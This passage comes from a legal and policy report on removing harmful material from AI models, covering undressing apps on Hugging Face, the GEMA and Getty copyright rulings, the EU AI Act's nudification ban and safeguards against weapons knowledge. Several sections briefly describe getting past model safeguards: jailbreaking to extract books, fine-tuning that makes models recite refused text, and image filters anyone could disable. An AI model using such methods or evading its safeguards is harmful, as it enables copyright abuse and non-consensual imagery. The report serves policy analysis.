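The researchers found that 73% of the requests, about 790, were sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the submitted picture, and 95% of those people were women. Minors were the targets of 6.7% of the sexual requests, roughly 50 in one week. Most of the targets were not celebrities, as 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

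Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise themselves as sexual would attract more such requests. That is reasonable for those Spaces, but 73% may be too high for ordinary ones. Visitors who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again, and the researchers kept no identifiers to show how many people made the requests. People whom ChatGPT has refused may also gather at sites without filters. The test is clear evidence that people seek out these tools for abuse, but weaker evidence of how common abuse is across the site.

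The audit also found posts in which users compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved a victim's face. These posts are stored text, so a host can read and remove them without testing anything.

### Whether the host can filter what it runs

Hugging Face reportedly replied that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. It acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. Senator Maggie Hassan repeats both statements from a WIRED report in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress.

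The claim is plausible if it means that no single filter could cover every Space, since a Space can contain almost any code, receive requests as text, pictures or sound, and return results in many formats. But a host can deal with image editors without such a filter. It could make a standard output check a condition of free computing, or refuse to rank an image editor until it had passed a test.

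OctoML, a smaller inference host that generated images for Civitai's users, has done something similar. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that, after an investigation into the images OctoML was producing, the company added a filter that blocked a request for a nude woman. OctoML had an easier job because it knew it was handling image requests.

An update of 5 August to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype the group built to test whether an application can make non-consensual intimate images. The group ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces and automatically found some that could. The prototype tests each application instead of watching every prompt, so it does not disprove the company's statement, but it does show that the company could find many of the dangerous Spaces without a universal filter. Staff would still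 have to review the results, because a model that can undress people in images may also restore old photographs.

Gorwa and Veale worried that sites like Hugging Face were too small to analyse models properly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions that Nvidia has since bought the company. Size is a weaker excuse after that purchase.

AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them. Whether this gave Hugging Face knowledge under Article 6 depends on how specific the notice was. A general warning that many Spaces lack safeguards is not enough, but a list of addresses with a test result for each could be. An outside group can therefore do some of the searching that Article 8 prevents governments from requiring the host to do.

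*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online. The Commission's strongest powers under the DSA apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It put ChatGPT in that group, as a search engine, in August 2026 (Lellouche, 2026, *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés*). Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably well below the threshold in 2023. Smaller hosts still have to handle notices, but Shultz and colleagues object that relying on notices leaves victims to find the material themselves.

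Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July and requested an answer by 20 August. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they went public, whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs, and how many Spaces it had removed. She also asked about the roles of Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service in preventing misuse. Hugging Face could write the code for a standard check, the operator could install it, and the developer could train the model to refuse, but if the operator and developer do nothing, only Hugging Face can shut down the Space.

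Her last question was how a person can tell Hugging Face that someone has used one of its tools to make intimate images of them. For people in the EU, Article 16 already requires the company to provide an easy way to report illegal content. But the victim still needs the address of the Space, which they may not be able to find from the picture.

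## When a model counts as a copy of a protected work

The novelist who wants repository host B to remove developer A's model has to show that the model's weights contain a copy of her book. A copyright owner decides who may copy a work, and a company that downloads or stores a file copies whatever is in it. If A's weights contain the novel, then B, fine-tuner C and inference host D have all copied it, even if none of them has ever used the model to generate a page of it. Otherwise, she can complain only about A's training and about answers that reproduce her text.

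In November 2025 a German court and an English court gave opposite answers, a week apart.

### Nine German songs

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and then asked for the first and second verses. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. Some of the words were changed, but the songs were easy to recognise. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics.

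The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The court first considered whether the models had memorised the songs. OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how easily a user can do this, OpenAI gave the chatbot a riddle of 13 small tasks whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle supported GEMA's case, because GEMA's lawyers had not needed such an elaborate prompt. It also found the lyrics too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

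The court next considered whether memorised lyrics are a copy. EU law covers copying "by any means and in any form", and German courts ask whether something physical holds the work in a way that lets people perceive it, if necessary with a device. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but still counts as a copy, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file. GEMA therefore did not have to show which weights held which song. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from all their training data. The court replied that this description did not matter if people could get the lyrics back out. The EDPB reasons similarly about personal data.

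OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows companies to copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes when assembling a dataset, but held that it does not cover copies that stay in the model, because they serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. That would affect almost every large language model, since developers can rarely rule out memorisation.

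The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. The law firm Härting was surprised that the lower court had not referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found a copy in the model and held that offering the model to the public was a separate infringement. The order by LG München I (2026) also forbids Suno to copy the works in the United States for training. The case numbers show that the same chamber decided both cases, so the second ruling extends the first but does not independently confirm it.

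### Getty's photographs

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused the developer Stability AI of taking millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights people can download. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not link the training to the UK. It did so before the High Court's judgment, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), came out on 4 November.

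Getty's main remaining copyright claim was for *secondary infringement*. UK law forbids a business to import or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the model in the UK.

Getty won several of the arguments it needed. The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule can apply to a file of weights. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, she also treated offering the weights for download in the UK, where people did download them, as importing them. Stability would have had the necessary knowledge too, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared in the model's pictures. But the claim failed because an infringing copy must first be a copy, and Adde (2026) explains in *Getty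 Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures.

The Munich and London courts reasoned differently about what a model is, but they also had different evidence, so their rulings may contradict each other less directly than The Freelance suggests. GEMA showed the Munich court lyrics that the model had reproduced, while the High Court found that Stable Diffusion stored none of the pictures. An English judge who saw a language model reproduce a whole song might find that its weights contain a copy. The rest of Getty's argument would then apply, since an article can be intangible.

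The High Court let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the judge thought the appeal had a real prospect of success and raised a novel and important point. Getty says the court gave too little weight to section 27(3) of the UK's copyright act, under which the test is whether making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in 2026. The High Court's reading stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it.

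### How much of a book comes out

Under the Munich test, the answer depends on what a particular model has memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* shows how much this can vary. The researchers tested four commercial models in two steps. They first gave a model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's refusals), which the method allowed if a model did not comply. The researchers then kept asking for more and measured what share of the book appeared almost word for word in the answers.

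In the best run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of a book, but most experiments on the eleven in-copyright books recovered a tenth or less. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these results, because the settings differed between models. Cooper and colleagues found that open-weight models vary too.

A rights holder therefore has to test each work in each model. Extracting only a small share of a work does not settle whether the model counts as a copy, because a tenth of a 100,000-word novel is still 10,000 words, and a different prompt might extract more.

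A model can also contain a text that it refuses to recite. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested three models that refuse to give long passages from protected books. The researchers fine-tuned them on some of an author's books, then gave them plot summaries of other books by the same author and sampled 100 answers to each. The fine-tuned models recited passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. C could cause this by accident, and the books its model began to recite would not appear in C's own training data.

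Under the Munich ruling, a model that counts as a copy of a work still counts as one if it refuses to output the work. The court said that a work can be in the model even if extracting it requires special knowledge or full access to the weights.

### The operator and the person who writes the prompt

OpenAI wanted the court to consider the user's part in producing the lyrics. The court held that the operator of the model is normally responsible, because it controls what happens. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who simply asks for a song's lyrics.

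A prompt like OpenAI's riddle might make the user responsible for the output. A long jailbreak might too, although the court did not have to decide which prompts would. Responsibility can shift to the user in this way only for outputs. OpenAI did not argue that anyone else was responsible for the copies inside its models, and the court held it liable for them because it supplied the models. A user who tricks a chatbot into reproducing a novel could therefore be liable for that output, while the operator remains liable for the copy stored in the model.

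Other courts may rule similarly. Getty won a trade mark claim over some of Stable Diffusion's outputs, and Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, says that model providers cannot pass this liability on to users. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright.

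Härting advises companies that only use a model to check that its developer trained it lawfully and has the necessary licences, because rights holders can seek injunctions and damages from these companies too.

### What the remedies change

The Munich order bans OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and, separately, in its chatbot's answers. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. GEMA can enforce either ban before the appeal ends if it deposits €200,000 as security. The order does not specify how OpenAI must comply.

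An output filter could satisfy the second ban but not the first, because it leaves the lyrics in the weights. To satisfy the first, OpenAI could use unlearning to remove the songs, retrain without them or get a licence. It might also move the weights abroad, since Hogan Lovells describes the first ban as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, where OpenAI ran some of its servers. If that is right, OpenAI could obey the order by moving the weights and filtering the answers, without changing the weights themselves.

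A company does not necessarily avoid a ban by withdrawing a model. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4 in ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, but the order still covers it. Under German law, a company that has infringed a right normally has to promise to pay a penalty if it does so again in order to avoid a ban, and OpenAI had made no such promise.

SCL reports that Getty gave up its copyright claim about outputs after Stability used a filter to block the prompts in question. The filter could help only on services that Stability controlled.

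Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors requires it to destroy the pirated book files it downloaded and its copies of them, but not to destroy or retrain any model. In June 2025, a US judge had ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, an American exception for some unlicensed copying, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Mills puts the library at more than 7 million books and the settlement at $1.5 billion. The two sides filed the agreement in September 2025, and it received final approval in July 2026. The authors gave up claims about past conduct, but not claims about outputs that reproduce their books.

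The authors received a large payment and an end to the library, but an author whose book is in the model's weights would need to bring a separate case to have it removed.

### One memorised song in the fictional chain

Suppose A trained its model in the United States and the model memorised a song's lyrics. C's derived model still contains them, and application builder E's chatbot recites them when a user asks. The table shows how the rulings would apply if the other companies' machines were all in Germany or all in the UK.

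| Party | Under the Munich rulings | Under the High Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Copies the lyrics if it stores the weights in Germany; may also infringe by offering the model there | Can distribute the weights, which are not an infringing copy |
| Repository host B | Stores a copy, and loses its immunity if it ignores a valid notice | Has no copy to remove |
| Fine-tuner C | Copies the lyrics when it downloads A's model and when it stores its own | Can store and publish its model |
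| Inference host D | Stores a copy, and may be liable for the answers | May be liable for the answers |
| Application builder E | May be liable for the answers, but holds no weights | May be liable for the answers |

The right-hand column assumes that an English court would treat the song as the High Court treated Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the model's answers before judgment, so the entries about answers are left open.

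In Germany, the songwriter's strongest step is to send B a notice with one plain prompt and the lyrics it produces. C cannot defend itself by showing that its own data never included the song. E can filter the lyrics, but B, C and D would have to replace or delete their weights to remove the copies they hold.

It is less clear whether D or E is the "operator" responsible for the recital. OpenAI developed the model, ran it and offered the chatbot, so the court had no reason to separate these roles. Here, D runs the model, while E chose it and decides what the chatbot may say. The songwriter could sue both, and a contract between them might settle who finally pays.

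In the UK, the songwriter would have to focus the claim on the model's answers, unless a court accepted its recital of the lyrics as proof that the weights contain a copy. A win for Getty on appeal could change this for every party that imports or distributes the model. Getty's argument depends on how the developer made the model, so it could apply even to a model that cannot recite the song. In that case, the model could still be an infringing copy after A had made it unlearn the lyrics perfectly, and B, C and D would need a licence or a model that A had trained without the song.

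## What AI laws require of each party

Requests for erasure, takedown notices and copyright claims usually start with someone who has been harmed, such as the woman the chatbot accuses or the songwriter. The EU AI Act instead gives companies duties according to their role, and authorities can enforce them even if nobody complains. Most of these duties concern documents and risk management rather than what a particular model can produce. The clearest exception is a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual images of children.

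### The roles in the AI Act

The Act treats models and systems separately. Developer A's language model is a *general-purpose model* because it can do many kinds of task. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model becomes part of an AI *system* when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface.

The *provider* of a model or system develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in its work. A *distributor* is another company in the supply chain that makes a system available in the EU.

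| Role | Example in the fictional chain | Main duties | Closest thing to a duty to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer A | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | The European Commission can request safeguards or a recall |
| Provider of a system | Application builder E | Tell people they are talking to an AI; many more duties if the system is high-risk | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules |
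| Deployer | A shop that uses E's chatbot to answer customers | Follow the instructions for a high-risk system and monitor it | Stop using a high-risk system that presents a risk |
| Distributor | A reseller of E's chatbot | Check a high-risk system's paperwork | Correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, or make sure the provider does |

*High-risk* systems include those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

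E's public chatbot is probably not high-risk, so the Act does not require E to correct the accusation against the woman. If a recruitment firm turned the chatbot into a tool for screening applicants, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system, and E would have to tell it about known failures, such as invented criminal records. E could avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

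A's duties as a model provider began in August 2025, or will begin in August 2027 if it released the model before August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can request information from model providers, test their models and ask them to add safeguards or recall a model (European Commission, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use these powers and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. E can complain to the Commission if A breaks the rules. A recall would stop A from supplying its model, but would not delete the copies that fine-tuner C and inference host D hold.

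The Commission does not expect providers of models released before August 2025 to retrain them or make them unlearn material where that is impossible, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify any such case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training content. This concession covers only the AI Act, so it does not affect the woman's rights under the GDPR or the songwriter's copyright.

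A developer can also pass the role of model provider to somebody else. Suppose A first supplies its model to E outside the EU and clearly rules out any use in the EU, but E builds the model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in the EU. The Commission would then treat E as the provider of both the model and the chatbot, so E would have to summarise the model's training data even though it had never seen it.

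### When fine-tuner C becomes a model provider

C has altered A's model and published the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), C becomes a model provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rule of thumb, the Commission asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

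By the earlier estimate, training A's 70-billion-weight model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold for C is therefore

6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

If C trains all the weights on 1 billion tokens of its own data, it uses

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is one 15,000th of A's total and one 5,000th of the threshold. At the chip speed and price used earlier for retraining, the work would cost C about $600. To cross the threshold, C would have to train on 5 trillion tokens and spend about $2.9 million.

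C can do this calculation only if it knows or can estimate A's figure. Otherwise, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and A's model used fewer. C's threshold would therefore be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which it would reach by training on 79 billion tokens at a cost of about $46,000. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can thus make companies that fine-tune its model subject to the Act's duties after much less training.

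The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that even then, fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that these providers need to document only their own changes and the data they used for them. Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

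The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to the harmful knowledge added, although it is easy to measure. Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce books it had refused to quote, and a small adapter can enable an image model to generate a particular woman's face. Neither needs close to a third of the computing used for the original training. If C stays below the threshold, it has no duties as a model provider. A's duties last as long as its model is in use, but they cover changes that A makes or has others make for it, and the Commission accepts that a developer cannot foresee everything that others will do. There may therefore be no model provider responsible under the Act for knowledge that C adds.

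The European Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding, although it will use them to guide enforcement. A court could disregard the one-third figure and consider what a fine-tuner changed.

### The relief for open-weight models

Developers of some open-weight models have fewer duties. If A qualifies, it does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or the usual information for companies that build on its model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, because publishing the weights does not show what the model was trained on.

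To qualify for relief, A must license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it without payment, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information about its use, including its limitations. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to get separate permission. The licence may still include proportionate safety terms that forbid particularly dangerous uses. Models with systemic risk get no relief even if they meet these conditions.

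This exemption can make removal harder, because C and E may have to trace a fault using only the information A chose to make public. A company that builds a product on a comparable closed model has a right to documentation from the model's developer.

### The ban on systems that make abuse images

The new ban covers realistic images, videos, audio and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A second part covers child sexual abuse material, whether or not the child is real. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both parts took effect on 2 December.

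A provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service in either of two cases:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case matters for general image editors. Their safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Under recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it.

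Recital 12's examples of safeguards are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on notices. Only the first two affect the model's weights. A company that runs an image editor on its own machines could therefore comply by using good filters, without removing the harmful ability from the model.

The rule for deployers is narrower, because they break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Making it by accident does not count. An advertising agency that edits product photographs with an unsafe image editor is not in breach, even if the provider is. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI privately. A man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photograph may be committing a crime under national law, but he is not a deployer.

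The part on children has an exception for people with a defence under national law. Recital 13 mentions police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. The exception could let providers test their safeguards lawfully, but only where national law gives them that defence.

Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany, the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). The Commission generally supervises a system itself if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of one of the largest online platforms.

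### Correcting a model after open-source release

A developer cannot change copies of its weights on other people's machines, and Recital 12 allows for this. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

For an open-weight release, reasonable measures might include publishing a safer version, withdrawing the old download and warning known users, though the recital does not specify any of these. It plainly does not require a developer to retrieve every copy, but it sets no minimum.

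The allowance concerns correction after release, but before release the provider still has to consider how people might foreseeably get around its safeguards without significant technical modification. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) describes how Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a filter that anyone who downloaded the model could easily disable. If disabling such a filter is not a "significant" modification, a developer of open weights has to rely on measures built into the weights, such as filtering the training data or unlearning.

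Adapters are a harder case. Training one to produce prohibited images takes some skill and effort, but using a published one takes minutes. The regulation does not define "significant technical modification", so a developer could argue that an adapter always counts as one. An authority could reply that the misuse is foreseeable because adapters are readily available.

According to Köver, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch has warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others, because this would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver thinks the new rules avoid this problem by treating a person who deliberately removes safeguards as responsible for a new system. This reading is sensible, but neither the ban nor recital 12 states it expressly. Holding that person responsible also helps only if authorities can find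 them, and many people who publish adapters are anonymous.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights published alone, because it applies to systems, and a file of weights without an interface is normally only a model. The reference to open-source releases suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to cover some of them, and a developer that publishes weights with ready-to-run software has probably released a system. Someone who uploads only an adapter has a better argument that the ban does not apply. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

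### Where repository host B falls

Storing a model's files clearly does not make B its provider. The Commission's guidelines give almost this exact example, in which a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository and remains its provider. B is not obviously a distributor either, since the Act defines distributors by the AI systems they make available, rather than models.

Hugging Face Spaces and similar hosted applications fit the definition of a system much better. Suppose a user builds an undressing tool from an open-weight model and B runs it on its machines. The user is the most likely provider. B could be the distributor, but the ban applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. *Placing on the market* means making something available in the EU for the first time, so the ban may not cover a company that only passes on a system already on the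 market.

B is probably not a prohibited deployer, because it does not run the tool for the purpose of making abuse images. If it offered an image editor under its own name, it would be the provider and would need adequate safeguards. Some hosts fall between these two cases because they choose which applications to promote, supply the computers and charge for their use. The regulation does not specify how much of this makes a host responsible for the system.

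The ban may affect B more through takedown notices, since the teacher can now cite a law against supplying an application that undresses her.

Shultz and colleagues recommend that the law also cover misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which show a named politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool. They found 22 members of the European Parliament featured on such sites. They would also require hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars to check whom they serve. These companies are much easier to find than the anonymous operators behind the tools.

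### The first day of the ban

On the morning of 2 December, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked the ten most-visited undressing sites and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

Indicator also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture for its content. Eight began the process without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mainly relied on checkboxes and warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent.

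A checkbox is very weak evidence of consent, because the person who ticks it is usually not the person in the picture. Recital 12 requires systems intended for intimate images to collect and demonstrate consent reliably. Indicator's test does not prove that the sites broke the ban, because the ban covers identifiable people and the woman in the test picture did not exist. The test was also too early to show whether enforcement works. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

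At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The labels may be wrong, but if they are right, the roles are divided as in the fictional chain. The site's operator is the provider of an undressing system, and Alibaba is the provider of the general-purpose model inside it. Other sites could still use the model if action were taken against one of them. Anyone taking action against Alibaba would have to show that it had released a *system* without adequate safeguards.

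Other companies help the sites operate. Indicator found that the sites relied on Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta ran ads for the platform behind one of them. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026).

### What developers of open video models report

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends partly on the state of the art, so both what developers can do and what they already do matter. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten families of open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. They searched the developers' technical reports and licences for measures against non-consensual intimate images.

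| Measure | Developers that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 of 10, each in less than a paragraph |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or protection against tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Testing for the ability to make sexual content | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| A licence term on such images | 5 of 10 |

Two developers mentioned none of these measures. No developer reported testing whether someone could restore the ability by fine-tuning, the obvious test for a model that anyone can alter. Developers may have done more than they reported, and the researchers read only English reports. The researchers asked all ten developers for more information and received one brief reply. Under the new ban, a developer whose release counts as a system takes a risk if it says nothing about its safeguards, because they must demonstrably work.

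The best evidence that filtering training data helps comes from image models. Stability AI filtered adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On Civitai, searches for sexual images made with the 1.x versions returned more than 179,000 results, against 128 for the 2.x versions. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because far fewer people used the later versions at all. A fairer measure is the ratio of sexual to ordinary models that users built from each set of versions, which was 49 to 100 for 1.x and 20 to 100 for 2.x.

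Filtering does not always work so well. Alibaba reported filtering the training data for its video model Wan 2.1 but did not explain how. In searches for models on Civitai and an archive of its content, the Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of the sexual results and 41% of the others. The 62% figure covers all kinds of sexual content, so it does not show how much was abusive.

Distributors' choices also affect whether a harmful model stays available. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then organised to copy more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

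Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are worthwhile even while other companies' models remain available, because added difficulty deters casual users, and many of the people who make these images are teenagers. They compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing search links to pirated films and music raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect, since one determined abuser can still do a victim great harm. But the law requires providers to reduce the likelihood of abuse, even if another provider has been careless.

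### The frontier laws of three US states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. All three laws focus on very large developers. New York's main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

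California and New York require these developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, where a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. California also protects employees who report dangers. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

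None of these duties requires a developer to remove anything from a model. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a promise in that framework to remove a dangerous ability would have some legal force. But the developer decides whether to make that promise. The framework also concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so the accusation against the woman, the teacher's pictures and the songwriter's lyrics are far outside its scope.

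These laws also do not cover most of the companies involved. California's applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A used about a sixteenth of that, so the law would not cover it, however high its revenue. The law would cover C only if C used that much computing power itself, and its 1-billion-token run used less than a 200,000th of the threshold. B and D do not become frontier developers by storing or running someone else's model, even a very powerful one. A large company that owns a repository might have duties for the models it trains, but not for those its users upload.

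## Removing knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks

The safety tester in the fictional chain found that application builder E's chatbot gives dangerous help with a weapon. This may be the most serious complaint anyone makes about developer A's model, but the tester has no personal claim to a remedy, unlike the woman, who has rights over her personal data, and the novelist, who owns her book. Nobody owns the knowledge of how to build a weapon, and the people it could harm are members of the public who have never heard of A.

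Much of this knowledge is also lawful to publish. Scientific journals print research on dangerous viruses, and security researchers describe software flaws so that others can fix them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) notes that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons. Researchers call such knowledge *dual-use*. Every document that contributed to a dangerous answer may be legal, so a takedown notice about any of them would probably fail. The danger is that a model can combine the information in these documents and guide someone who lacks the training to do so alone.

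### Who raises the alarm

A developer can test a model before anyone else has it, then delay or restrict its release. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had set the threshold itself, although California can now fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework.

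Outside testers can report a problem to the developer or publish a warning, but they cannot make the company act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and studies safeguards, cannot either, because it is not a regulator. The European Commission can request safeguards or a recall. But company A trained its model with too little computing power for EU law to presume systemic risk, so it probably has no duty under the AI Act to look for this kind of danger.

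Governments can also affect who has access to a model without changing its weights. Virtualization Review (June 2026) cited trouble over two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a sign that access is easily lost when safety, capacity and government oversight conflict.

### The safeguards and who can apply them

The table lists the main safeguards in the order in which they apply.

| Safeguard | When it applies | Who can apply it | Does it stay with downloaded weights? |
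|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Before training | Developer; fine-tuner for its own data | Yes, but someone can teach the model the missing material |
| Unlearning | After training | Anyone with the weights and the skill | Yes, until someone reverses it |
| Refusal training | After training | Developer or fine-tuner | Yes, until further training weakens it |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | While the model runs | Inference host, application builder, or a developer that runs its own model | No |
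| Control of access | Before and during use | Whoever supplies the model or service | No |

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. A *classifier* is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores a request or an answer and can block it. It can take the meaning of a text into account, so it is harder to evade than a list of forbidden words, but it can also block a legitimate question from a nurse or a chemistry student.

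Who gets access to a model can depend on its safeguards as well as on what it knows. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic sells Fable widely and restricts Mythos to approved partners.

### Filtering the training data

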